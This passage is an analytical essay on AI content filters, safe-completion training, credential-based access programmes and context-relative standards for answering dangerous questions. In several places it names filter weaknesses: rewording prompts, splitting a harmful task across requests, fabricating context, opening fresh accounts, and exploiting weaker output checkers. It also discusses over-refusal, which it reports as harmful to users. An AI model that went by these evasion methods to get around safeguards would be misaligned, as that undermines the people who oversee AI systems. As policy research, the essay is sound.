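A filter can preserve more useful information by giving part of an answer instead of refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes training models to do this. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. The newer method judges whether the model's output would "materially lower the barrier" to a harmful act. A broad overview is usually acceptable, but detailed instructions and troubleshooting are not.

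During training, each response gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is one multiplied by the other. Suppose a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.18. If a general answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, it gets 0.6, and if a curt refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, it gets 0.1, so the model learns to prefer the general answer.

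The method isn't purely a content filter. If a user says they want to hurt somebody, the policy requires the model to refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. But for grey-zone requests, where users don't reveal such plans, the decision depends mostly on what the answer contains.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the model trained on safe completions was about as safe as the other and scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. They also compared two released models, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. When GPT-5 Thinking gave an unsafe answer about biology, graders rated the harm as moderate or high 15% of the time, compared with 43% for o3. GPT-5 Thinking was also newer and more capable, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

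OpenAI has since added the approach to its published rules. In the February edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) said that some categories of instruction required "refusal or extra caution". By October, OpenAI had changed this to "refusal or safe completion".

Users seem to prefer partial answers to flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate responses to requests while imagining a harmless or a malicious motive. General answers without usable detail produced less than half as many negative reactions as flat refusals, and the imagined motive made almost no difference. But these answers were deliberately vague, with no mention that anything had been left out. Askell and colleagues want a model to be open about not helping fully, and people may like a partial answer less once they know it is partial.

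A more serious problem is that general answers are not reliably safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. An AI grader judged 58% of general answers to the ambiguous prompts unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task.

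This doesn't mean adding detail makes an answer safer. Models may give general answers mainly when a prompt is especially risky. Uppaal and colleagues also relied on artificial prompts and automatic grading. Still, their explanation is plausible: an answer without instructions can reveal how something works or where it is weak.

Small changes in wording mattered too. The researchers worded each ambiguous request in five ways. On average, all five answers were safe for only 53% of the requests, and for another 25% some were safe and some were not. If rewording a question can change the result, a filter is unpredictable and not hard to get around.

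Specificity is also a poor guide to what Bostrom calls idea hazards. A superintelligent answerer could use one short sentence, containing no instructions, to tell a specialist which of several approaches works, and a filter that judged by detail would probably let that sentence through.

### Discoveries that nobody has made

A list of dangerous facts cannot include facts that nobody knows yet. A list drawn up in 2025 could not have named the weaknesses that AI models found in cryptography in 2026. AI systems have produced other new knowledge too. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 made a high-resolution elevation map of a third of Venus. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, designed proteins, and nearly half of them attached to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. A superintelligent answerer would presumably produce much more new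 knowledge.

A list of topics does better, since a ban on code-breaking would have covered those weaknesses. But people choose topics by looking at past dangers, so the filter will let through a dangerous discovery from a branch of science that has never caused harm.

New knowledge also lacks a track record. Suppose a million people have learned a fact and none of them has used it to cause a disaster. If each had the same independent chance of doing so, that chance is probably below three in a million, because a higher one would have led to at least one disaster more than 95% of the time. Most of what libraries hold has a reassuring record of this kind. When nobody has learned a fact yet, there is no such record from which to estimate an upper limit on the chance of misuse.

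There is also no publicly available version of the information to keep H low. Anthropic says its tests found that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", and a superintelligent answerer could often do the same. But a patient's doctor couldn't find a new treatment elsewhere either. Novelty raises both sides of the inequality, so it isn't in itself a reason to refuse, and mainly makes a wrong decision more harmful.

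One response is to block every new discovery until someone has examined it. That would be coherent, but it would delay most of the answers that make a superintelligent answerer worth having. Another is to have an AI read each answer and predict what would happen if everyone who might ask received it. The AI would have to be very capable, because a weak one might not recognise that a page of unfamiliar mathematics was dangerous. Wybitul notes that the systems that check a model's output are sometimes weaker than the model, to avoid slowing it down, and that attackers can exploit the gap.

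A strong checker would judge answers by their consequences and change its verdicts as the world changed, so it would no longer be a fixed content filter. But it could still treat every user alike. The trouble with new discoveries therefore comes mostly from using a list fixed in advance, and a company could solve much of it without learning anything about the user.

### Harm that builds up across answers

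A filter normally judges one answer at a time, but answers that are each acceptable alone can be dangerous together. Classification by compilation addresses the same problem.

Repetition alone doesn't cause this problem. Suppose the filter allows an answer only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. After a thousand such answers, the total expected benefit still exceeds the total expected harm, provided the harms add up. The filter goes wrong when the answers together are more harmful than the sum of their individual harms, because each answer can then pass the test even if the collection would fail it.

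A filter could still prevent the harm by withholding one indispensable part, ideally the one that honest people need least. Wybitul admits that this may not always be possible, because every part of some dangerous knowledge might also be essential for harmless work. A superintelligent answerer makes it even harder, since a user who can't get one part could ask for a different way to reach the same goal, and the part would no longer be indispensable.

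Askell and colleagues suggest that thinking about policies rather than single replies can help with users who split a harmful task into separate requests. A filter could also keep a record of what it has told each person, but it would then need to recognise the same person across conversations. It would no longer be a fixed content filter, because two people could get different replies to the same question.

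### Which complaints survive?

Even with familiar knowledge, a filter can cause more harm than it prevents if it turns away people who would have used the answer to prevent harm. Take the $10 billion disaster from the earlier table, with one attacker in 100,000 askers and an expected harm of $100,000 per asker. Suppose one asker in 1,000 is a defender who would use the answer to prevent $200 million of other damage. Defenders then prevent an average of $200,000 per asker, so refusing everybody does more harm than answering everybody. The filter's designers would miss this if they counted only attackers and curious members of the public.

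The table shows how the three complaints fare for different kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Does the filter track a real danger? | Does it make mistakes? | Does it defeat its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts that could do limited harm | Yes, on average | Yes, it helps a few thieves | No |
| Familiar expertise that could cause a disaster | Yes, while estimates are current | Yes, it refuses many honest experts | Only if it blocks too many defenders |
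| Anything like Bostrom's easy nukes | Yes, for almost any recipient | Hardly any | No |
| Discoveries nobody has made | Only if they fall under a listed topic | Yes, and nobody can estimate how many | Often, since it may release the worst ones |
| Answers that are dangerous only together | No, the danger lies in the combination | Yes | Yes, unless it can withhold an essential part |

The word "incoherent" is too strong for the first three rows. A fixed filter works best on answers like easy nukes, where knowing more about the recipient would hardly change the decision. It works worst on new discoveries and combinations of answers, which are the problems a superintelligent answerer would add to those filters already have. A company that relied on a fixed filter alone would refuse many honest people's questions about known dangers while letting through answers that reveal unknown ones.

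## Can an answerer know who is asking and why?

A company could refuse fewer honest people if it knew more about who was asking. Users can describe themselves, the company can infer more from their behaviour, or an outside party such as a passport office or a university can vouch for them. For example, someone who asks for the combination of the jeweller's safe may say that he is the jeweller. The company may see that he has also asked when the guard goes on holiday, or the safe's manufacturer may confirm that it sold him the safe.

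The strength of such evidence depends on how much more often it comes from honest people than from dishonest ones. A claim to be the jeweller is weak evidence because a thief can easily make it too, and once thieves learn that it works, it will be almost useless. An admission of bad intent is much stronger evidence, since hardly any honest people claim to be thieves.

### When the danger is to the user

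People have less reason to lie when they are the ones at risk. Someone with a heart condition who asks whether to stop taking a medicine usually wants the answerer to know about the condition. But people may still leave out facts that matter, and the system may not make good use of the facts it gets.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected advice about health and money from three leading models of that year. Professionals in both fields had created profiles of fictional users with low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once with no information about the user and once with the user's profile. Without the profile, answers scored about 5, or "safe". With it, they scored 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable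 users but only about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable.

The researchers then added as many as five facts about the user to the question. Scores for the most vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point lower than the judge gave when it didn't see the profile. Choosing the facts professionals thought most relevant worked no better than choosing the ones ordinary users said they would mention, perhaps because the two lists were nearly the same. No human experts checked the judge's ratings, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But it seems that users can tell a model roughly the right things and still get advice that is too risky for them.

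A model can also be told a crucial fact about the user and fail to act on it. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026), every request came with a note that the user was a teenager. Some requests were about drugs, alcohol or sex, and others asked for ordinary film and television recommendations. The researchers also changed one word in each ordinary request, so that "a good movie" became "an explicit movie". The table shows how often the answers were unsuitable for a teenager, for instance by recommending films rated for adults.

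| Model | Ordinary request | Same request with "explicit" | Request about drugs, alcohol or sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95% | 75% | 61% |
| Gemma-12B | 85% | 33% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80% | 47% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 45% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59% | 16% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | 91% | 19% |

For most models, asking for something more adult made the answer more suitable, largely because the alarming word led to refusals. Claude Haiku's change could be due to chance, and Gemini 3 Flash's answers became much less suitable. In two of the models, Misra and colleagues swapped the internal signals for the changed word between the two versions of a request. This affected the answers only when they made the swap in the early layers, which earlier research links to word meanings rather than reasoning.

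The first column is more worrying, because refusing a teenager's request for explicit films is reasonable. The models often recommended adult films even though they had been told the user's age. Most of the models are small and cheap, and the strongest ones may do better. But verifying a user's age achieves little if the model mostly responds to alarming words.

### What behaviour reveals

A user's behaviour is harder to fake than a statement because the user has to keep up the pretence. It can also expose someone who splits a harmful task into questions that look innocent. For their Nuclear Threat Initiative report, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed developers and other experts about specialised AI tools for biology. Several pointed out that even the number or pattern of queries can reveal unusual use.

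Nearly everything a system sees in a conversation comes from the user. Wybitul argues that attackers can easily fabricate the context a system infers from chats, and cites successful attacks of this kind. Someone who opens a new account for each question also leaves little pattern for the system to detect. Wybitul therefore wants evidence from outside the conversation.

### Wybitul's access controls

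Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default and letting people unlock particular subjects by proving something about themselves.

Experts would divide each field's sensitive knowledge into small categories and rank them by how often people use them for harm. Knowing how to obtain a dangerous microbe might rank differently from knowing how to run laboratory equipment, even if a project needs both. The company would then choose a credential for each category. In Wybitul's example from biology, basic knowledge requires no credential, a moderately risky category requires an identity check, and the riskiest requires a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user, and its main purposes are to deter misuse and to help investigators afterwards.

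As the model writes an answer, the system would identify the answer's category, which a separate classifier could do. Wybitul also suggests a more ambitious design, in which engineers move a model's knowledge of each category into its own module. The system would check the user's credentials whenever a module became active. An attacker who kept the module inactive would avoid the check but also lose access to the knowledge. The module design is entirely theoretical, and Wybitul has not built or tested any part of the scheme.

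If the user lacks the credential, the system's response would depend on the risk and the classifier's confidence. The system might refuse and name the missing credential. In a borderline case, it might write an answer but log the exchange and check the answer again before showing it. Users who repeatedly broke the rules could face tighter limits.

If a company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, because they can ignore the offer. Requiring credentials for answers that are now freely available does burden them. To estimate how much, Wybitul imagines a badly designed system that demands verification for every question about pathogen biology. This would add a verification step to 0.85% of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers wrongly refused.

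The 0.85% is only a rough estimate, because it comes from searching the topic labels of a million Claude conversations for words like "virus". The conversations came from the free and Pro plans, so they probably leave out a lot of professional research. The figure is also an average over all users, so it doesn't show how unevenly the burden would fall. The 0.85% could include nearly every question a virologist asks.

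### What a credential is worth

Suppose that 50% of honest askers hold a credential and only 1% of malicious ones do. The odds that a holder is malicious are then one-fiftieth of the odds for askers in general. The table applies this to the pooling calculation for questions about safes, with 10 million askers, 100 of them malicious, and a benefit of $10 to each honest asker who gets an answer.

| Group | Honest | Malicious | Odds of malice | Answer if an attacker would do less harm than |
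|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,999,900 | 100 | 1 to 100,000 | $1 million |
| Holders | 4,999,950 | 1 | 1 to 5 million | $50 million |
| Non-holders | 4,999,950 | 99 | 1 to 50,500 | $505,000 |

If an attacker would do $10 million of harm, a filter should refuse everyone unless it can check credentials. If it can, it should answer anyone who holds them, so five million honest people get an answer and the other five million are still refused.

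For a disaster costing $10 billion, the expected harm is still $2,000 per holder, so the answerer should refuse even credential holders. The credential would have to cut the odds of malice by another factor of 200 to make answering worthwhile. An access programme therefore has good reason to relax some restrictions for trusted users while keeping the strictest ones for everybody.

The share of attackers who hold a credential is also unlikely to stay at 1%. Once a credential unlocks something valuable, attackers have a reason to steal, borrow or earn one. If 10% of them succeeded, the odds that a credential holder is malicious would be one-fifth of the average instead of one-fiftieth.

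### OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity

Project Glasswing began with a limited group of chosen defenders, whereas other programmes let people apply. OpenAI started one for cybersecurity in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The Blue tier of the programme, now called Daybreak, is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply. The Red tier covers more advanced work, including authorised security assessments, and is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions.

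Individuals who want OpenAI's trusted cyber access must be adults and pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and the key makes it harder for anyone else to use their account.

Members get fewer refusals, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue members. OpenAI warns that members' requests may still be blocked if they seem abusive or "too ambiguous to safely complete". Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test. An identity check can't establish that permission, so the programme has to rely partly on promises and monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

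### Programmes for biology

In biology, OpenAI mainly vets organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The terms also require controls against misuse by the institution's staff and a report to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme, which gives selected institutions more detailed answers on topics with both helpful and harmful uses but still blocks answers associated with weapons.

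The safeguards for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research, rely even more on checking the recipient. Its first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna (Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*). According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treats its checks on customers as the "primary safeguard". The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But no automated monitor blocks dangerous answers in real time, so OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards and can withdraw access.

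GPT-Rosalind now has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery tier is for everyday scientific work and the Research tier is for more advanced projects. Discovery customers, whom OpenAI has vetted for less advanced work, get an older model and stricter monitoring than Research customers.

Carter and Butchello propose a similar trade-off between checking people beforehand and watching them afterwards. Their framework covers specialised tools, such as programs that design proteins, rather than chatbots.

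| Risk of the tool | To get a full copy | To use it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | No checks | No checks |
| Low | A relevant affiliation | No checks |
| Medium | Stronger proof of identity and a reason to use it | A relevant affiliation |
| High | A specific project that needs it | Stronger proof of identity and a reason to use it |

For stronger proof, the developer might ask for a video call or a government ID, along with publications that show the user is a scientist. To verify a specific project, the developer might check the grant or telephone a colleague. The requirements are lighter for people who use a tool on the developer's computers than for people who receive a full copy, because the developer can monitor the first group and cut them off but can't take back a copy.

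An academic at the University of Virginia doubts that developers would cooperate. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) points out that universities promote scientists partly for releasing their software openly, and that few promotion committees would give the same credit for a restricted tool. Running a managed service also costs money for as long as people use it.

Another proposal would have research institutions vouch for their scientists. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, model it on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. They argue that inspecting content works badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new design will do. Checking the user avoids this problem, which is a main weakness of fixed content filters when an answerer makes new discoveries.

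### What happens to applicants?

To calculate how well a programme works, an outsider would need to know what shares of honest and malicious people it admits. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak gives neither figure. There is some evidence about mistakes, but it doesn't show how common they are.

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher reports that OpenAI denied them individual access even though their identity check had succeeded. The researcher says that Anthropic's equivalent programme had approved them instantly and that OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team. Support staff replied that they could not explain or override the decision and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. This is a single complaint, and people who get in without trouble rarely post about it.

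OpenAI now lets some applicants try again, but support staff still can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. The company has apologised for an error in its verification process, after which it removed some individuals' access and told them to reapply. It doesn't say what went wrong or how many people lost access. If the process had approved people without checking them properly, some may have used the less restricted models before losing access.

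### Identity is not intent

Confirming who someone is does not reveal what they plan to do. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the conclusion. If it is right, the killer could have passed almost any check on his identity, employer and qualifications.

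Credentials may also select for the people most able to do harm. In the earlier example, there was one malicious holder for every 99 malicious non-holders. Suppose the holder is a specialist with a laboratory and years of training who lacks only one thing. If the answer raises his chance of success 99 times as much as it raises each of theirs, holders and non-holders are equally dangerous on average. The credential then achieves nothing, even though it cuts the odds of malice fiftyfold.

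Requiring people to identify themselves can still reduce harm by deterring them. A burglar is less likely to ask about a safe if he has to give his name first, even if nobody investigates him. Deterrence works poorly on people who don't expect to be caught or don't care if they are, and they may include some of those most willing to cause a disaster.

A company often doesn't know which person is behind a request, because many requests come through another firm's product or from an AI agent working for somebody. After the US government's export order of June 2026, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they might need controls on any internal tool or agent that sends prompts to a restricted model. OpenAI's programmes avoid part of this problem by forbidding members to pass their access on to customers, but this also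 keeps trusted access out of many useful products.

### Privacy, fairness and power

A company that checks identities could build up a record of what named people wanted to know. Some users will not ask about an embarrassing illness or a flaw in their employer's security if their name is attached. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools that analyse logs without exposing individuals. Alternatively, a university could confirm that a user is one of its scientists without naming them. The company would then know less about the user, but it would need the university's help to investigate misuse.

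A credential excludes some groups of honest people more than others. Suppose half of honest askers work at wealthy institutions, where 90% hold the credential, and the rest work elsewhere, where 10% do. Half of all honest askers still hold it, but those outside the wealthy institutions are nine times as likely to be refused. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. Daybreak is not available in every region, and GPT-Rosalind's academic plan is only for American universities. A disease outbreak can begin anywhere, so the scientists closest to it may lack access.

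One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted human reviewers instead of automatic checks, and Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who can't get a certificate. Both would help, but they take time and rely on someone's judgment. Hosting a tool online can also widen access, since users no longer need their own powerful computers.

Whoever decides on access also gains power over the applicants. OpenAI's terms for biology research allow it to suspend a customer at its sole discretion and change the rules by posting new ones. A government can also overrule a company's decisions about access. Discussing the June order, an official said Anthropic's models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

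Today, someone rejected by one company's customer vetting can often use a competitor's model. If one superintelligent answerer were far ahead of every alternative, rejection could mean losing access to the best medical research or the only warning of a security flaw. The people who controlled it could favour their allies and refuse their critics while citing safety. They would also receive its answers, and vetting customers would not limit what they themselves could ask.

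### Would a superintelligent answerer judge people better?

A superintelligent answerer could learn much more from a conversation than current systems do. It could ask a self-described locksmith questions that only a locksmith could answer, or notice that someone's questions made sense only as steps towards a burglary. It would also be much less likely to overlook a user's age because a request sounded innocent.

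Even a very intelligent answerer would be limited by the evidence because, as with Blackwell's degraded answers, processing a conversation can't add information about the user's intentions. If a careful thief and an honest locksmith send the same messages, the answerer can't use those messages to tell them apart, however intelligent it is. The thief could even have another AI write his side of the conversation. And some people decide to misuse an answer only after they receive it, so when they ask, they have no harmful plan for the answerer to detect.

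Suppose the answerer could nevertheless detect 99.9% of malicious askers while wrongly suspecting only 0.1% of honest ones. Among the 10 million people who asked about safes, it would refuse about 10,000 honest people, compared with the five million the credential excluded, and would miss an average of 0.1 attackers, compared with one. Although this would be a huge improvement, about 99% of the people it suspected would be innocent. That may be acceptable if they only lose an answer worth $10, but not if the company reports them to the police.

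To distinguish between people who send identical messages, the answerer would need other data, such as their purchases, movements or private correspondence. Nearly all users are honest, so nearly all of this data would be about honest people. The collection would be an information hazard, since a blackmailer or a repressive government could use it. Even without extra data, a system good at inferring intentions could probably also infer users' illnesses and political views, and perhaps the identities of anonymous users. Deleting its conclusions after every conversation would reduce these risks, but the system could then miss a harmful project spread over several conversations.

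Better inference would help most with users who have nothing to hide, such as a patient who forgets to mention a heart condition. The answerer could ask for the missing detail without keeping a file on anyone. More data would help it catch determined liars much more than greater intelligence would, so a company that wanted to catch them would be under constant pressure to collect more.

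## What would a context-relative standard have to specify?

Knowing more about who is asking helps only if the answerer has a rule for using that knowledge. A context-relative standard judges an answer by the harm expected from giving it to this recipient in this situation. As a formula, the answerer should answer only if

Σ (size of harm h) × [P(h | answer) − P(h | no answer)] ≤ L

The sum covers every harm on an agreed list. P(h | answer) is the probability of harm h if the recipient gets the answer, given everything the answerer knows about the recipient and the situation. P(h | no answer) is the probability of the same harm if the answerer refuses or gives a more general reply. L is a limit that rises with the benefit of answering, up to a ceiling.

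If the answerer knows nothing about the recipient and sets L equal to the benefit, this is the same test that a well-designed fixed filter applies to everyone who asks a question. But under this standard, the probabilities can change between recipients and from month to month. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. It similarly concludes that risk is not an intrinsic property of a whole model, because risk changes with the conditions of use.

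The formula is short, but anyone who wanted to apply it would have to settle nine things.

| Component | What it settles | For the jeweller's safe |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Which harms count, and to whom | Theft of stock worth $200,000 |
| Baseline | What would happen without the answer | A thief would have to drill |
| Recipient | Knowledge, materials and aims | The chance that the person asking is a thief |
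| Spread | Who else will learn the answer | The chance that a thief hears it second-hand |
| Defences | What stands in the way, now and soon | An alarm, and perhaps a guard |
| Record | What this person and any partners have already learned | Earlier questions about the guard |
| Limit | How much added harm the benefit justifies | Half the benefit, and never over $1,000 |
| Default | What to do when the estimates are too uncertain | Refuse and suggest a locksmith |
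| Review | When to reconsider | In a month, or when the defences change |

### Three people ask for the combination

Suppose a thief who knows the combination gets past the alarm and empties the safe half the time, while a thief who has to drill succeeds one time in ten. Learning the combination then raises the thief's chance of success by 40 percentage points and the jeweller's expected loss by $80,000. An honest person who is locked out can pay a locksmith $500 to open the safe, so the combination is worth $500 to that person.

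The first person to ask for the safe's combination is the jeweller, whose identity the manufacturer has confirmed. The second is an honest assistant who shares everything with a large group of friends. The third is an anonymous caller who claims to be the jeweller and has a one in ten chance of being a thief. The jeweller later hires a guard, who cuts a thief's chance of success to 5% with the combination and 1% without it.

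| Who asks | Chance that a thief learns the combination | Added harm without a guard | Added harm with a guard | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeweller | 0.1% | $80 | $8 | $250 |
| Assistant | 2% | $1,600 | $160 | $250 |
| Caller | 10% | $8,000 | $800 | $225 |

Without a guard, the answerer should tell only the jeweller. (The caller's limit is slightly lower because the answer has only a 90% chance of helping an honest person.) Once the guard starts work, the answerer can tell the assistant too, although the combination is the same and the assistant is no more discreet than before.

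Now suppose the assistant asked last week which nights the guard has off, and the answerer replied. If both facts reach a thief, he will come on one of those nights and the guard will make no difference. The added harm is $1,600 again, so the answerer should refuse.

The estimates don't always have to be precise. Without a guard, the caller would pass only if the chance that he was a thief were below about 0.3%, so the answerer can refuse him without knowing whether the true figure is 5% or 20%. The decision about the assistant is much closer. With the guard in place, raising the chance that the combination reaches a thief from 2% to 4% would reverse it.

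### What would happen without the answer?

Refusing to answer can itself cause harm. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child safety experts consistently described a chatbot's refusal to discuss a risky subject with a young person as harmful, because it wasted a chance to give support. The study recommends judging a response by whether it leaves the user better or worse off, instead of by whether it contains prohibited content. In the formula, harm from refusing belongs in P(h | no answer). If that harm is large enough, the difference is negative and the answer passes whatever the limit. The designer then has to leave the benefit of avoiding that harm out of L, or it will count twice.

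*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known method for comparing risk with a baseline. The method is for models that anyone can download, and the paper calls the risk they add "marginal risk". An assessor first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, and then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. Next, the assessor looks for evidence that the model adds risk, considers how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

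When Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six of them. They also judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk in fake intimate images of real people. The first judgment dates from early 2024, before AI sharply increased the number of flaws that people find, which shows why a standard needs a review date. Specific events should also trigger a review. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm a model could do later, such as after users retrain it, and recommends explicit triggers for retesting.

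Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. A context-relative standard would need the limit L to address the first problem and a default to address the second.

Baselines are easiest to estimate for common harms. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a harmful scenario as it would go without language models, relying heavily on how often similar events have happened, and then estimates how much the models add. This suits fraud or burglary, but a disaster that has never happened has no historical rate. The standard also has to state the increase in risk in absolute terms, because relative measures such as the leakage factor are misleading. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% increase in fatal heart attacks would be far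 worse than a 5% increase in fatal shark attacks.

### Baselines that drift upward

If the caller could get the combination from another AI system, giving it to him would add almost no harm, so the standard would allow it. But the other system's owner could reason the same way, and each could end up using the other as an excuse for answering.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem for whole models. A developer can compare a new model with, say, 2023 technology, or with the most dangerous models already available. With the second baseline, every release can look safe even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

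Anthropic and OpenAI justified allowing for lower safeguards on the grounds that safeguards achieve little if an equally capable rival has none. Williams and colleagues reply that a company often can't tell how capable or well protected a rival's model is. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, and two models together may enable something that neither could alone. To show that lowering its safeguards wouldn't raise total risk, a company would have to establish how capable and well protected the rival's model is and rule out both of these added harms.

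A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can satisfy any limit on the increase by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the total rises by 10%. One commenter imagines that each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and only a 10% chance of making it safe, and that the outcome depends on whichever developer builds one first. The risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer's contribution can seem small, at less than three percentage points, but it adds to a risk that was already unacceptable.

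A context-relative standard should use different baselines for different decisions. Whether refusing a recipient would prevent any harm depends on what he could get elsewhere today. Judging whether the total risk is acceptable requires a fixed year for comparison or an absolute limit. Aviation uses an absolute limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft maker can't exceed that limit on the grounds that a competitor's planes crash more often.

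An answerer could similarly set a total limit for each kind of harm and judge individual answers more strictly as it approached that limit. It would sometimes have to refuse requests even when this prevented no harm, because the recipient would ask a rival instead. That is a real drawback, but without the total limit the standard could keep loosening without anyone deciding that it should.

### Contextual integrity

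Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to judge the recipient without calculating anything. It defines privacy as an appropriate flow of information rather than as secrecy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) say in *Position* that a description of a flow needs five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. For example, a patient sends her medical data to a doctor for a check-up. If an employer receives the same data instead, the flow breaks an established norm.

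The safe's manufacturer might send the jeweller's combination to a locksmith, on condition that he use it only to open the safe at the owner's request. Everyone already knows that a locksmith may have the number on those terms and a stranger may not. Norms this settled are quicker to apply and more predictable than an estimate of expected harm.

Existing norms are less help with new kinds of information. When a flow breaks them, Nissenbaum's method is to consider who gains and who loses, how the flow affects values such as justice and democracy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting, such as healing in medicine. These are sensible questions, but answering them doesn't set a limit. Much dangerous knowledge isn't about any particular person, so there is nobody whose expectations help to set the norm, as a patient's do in medicine. *Context Reasoner* (2025) extends the theory from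 privacy to safety by treating both as flows of information, though a general scientific method fits its template much less naturally than a medical record does.

Researchers have often simplified the theory when applying it to language models. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine such works and found that only one treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information. The others mostly measured leaks of sensitive data, tried to minimise sharing or checked compliance with the law. Photographing a stranger on a train can be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy, so an answerer that used legality as its whole standard would miss some violations.

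*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) tested how language models apply these norms in conversation. One model played a person with private information, such as a home address, and another tried to obtain it. In the baseline version, the first model never gave the information to someone with no role and no reason to have it, and always gave it to the rightful recipient. However, all four models in the study sometimes disclosed the information when the need was real but the wrong person asked, as when a shop needs a customer's address for a delivery and someone from its marketing team requests it.

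Making the holder more sceptical reduced wrongful disclosures, but the holder could remain sceptical when the rightful recipient asked. The conversations were simulated and about personal data, and the scenarios differed in more than one way, so they don't show how often a holder would be fooled. They do suggest that a standard should assess separately whether somebody needs the answer and whether the person asking is the one who needs it. Otherwise, a thief could get the answer just by mentioning that the jeweller is locked out.

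### Pufferfish

Contextual integrity barely addresses what the recipient already knows. That knowledge is central to *Pufferfish*, Kifer and Machanavajjhala's framework for designing privacy rules, which requires a designer to specify the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, and the beliefs that attackers might start with. For a hospital database, the designer might let people learn that a patient is ill but not whether the illness is cancer or AIDS.

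For each protected pair s₁ and s₂, each assumed set of beliefs θ and each possible output, the system must then satisfy

P(output | s₁, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(output | s₂, θ)

and the same with s₁ and s₂ swapped. An attacker who thinks the two secrets equally likely before seeing the output will afterwards think one at most e^ε times as likely as the other.

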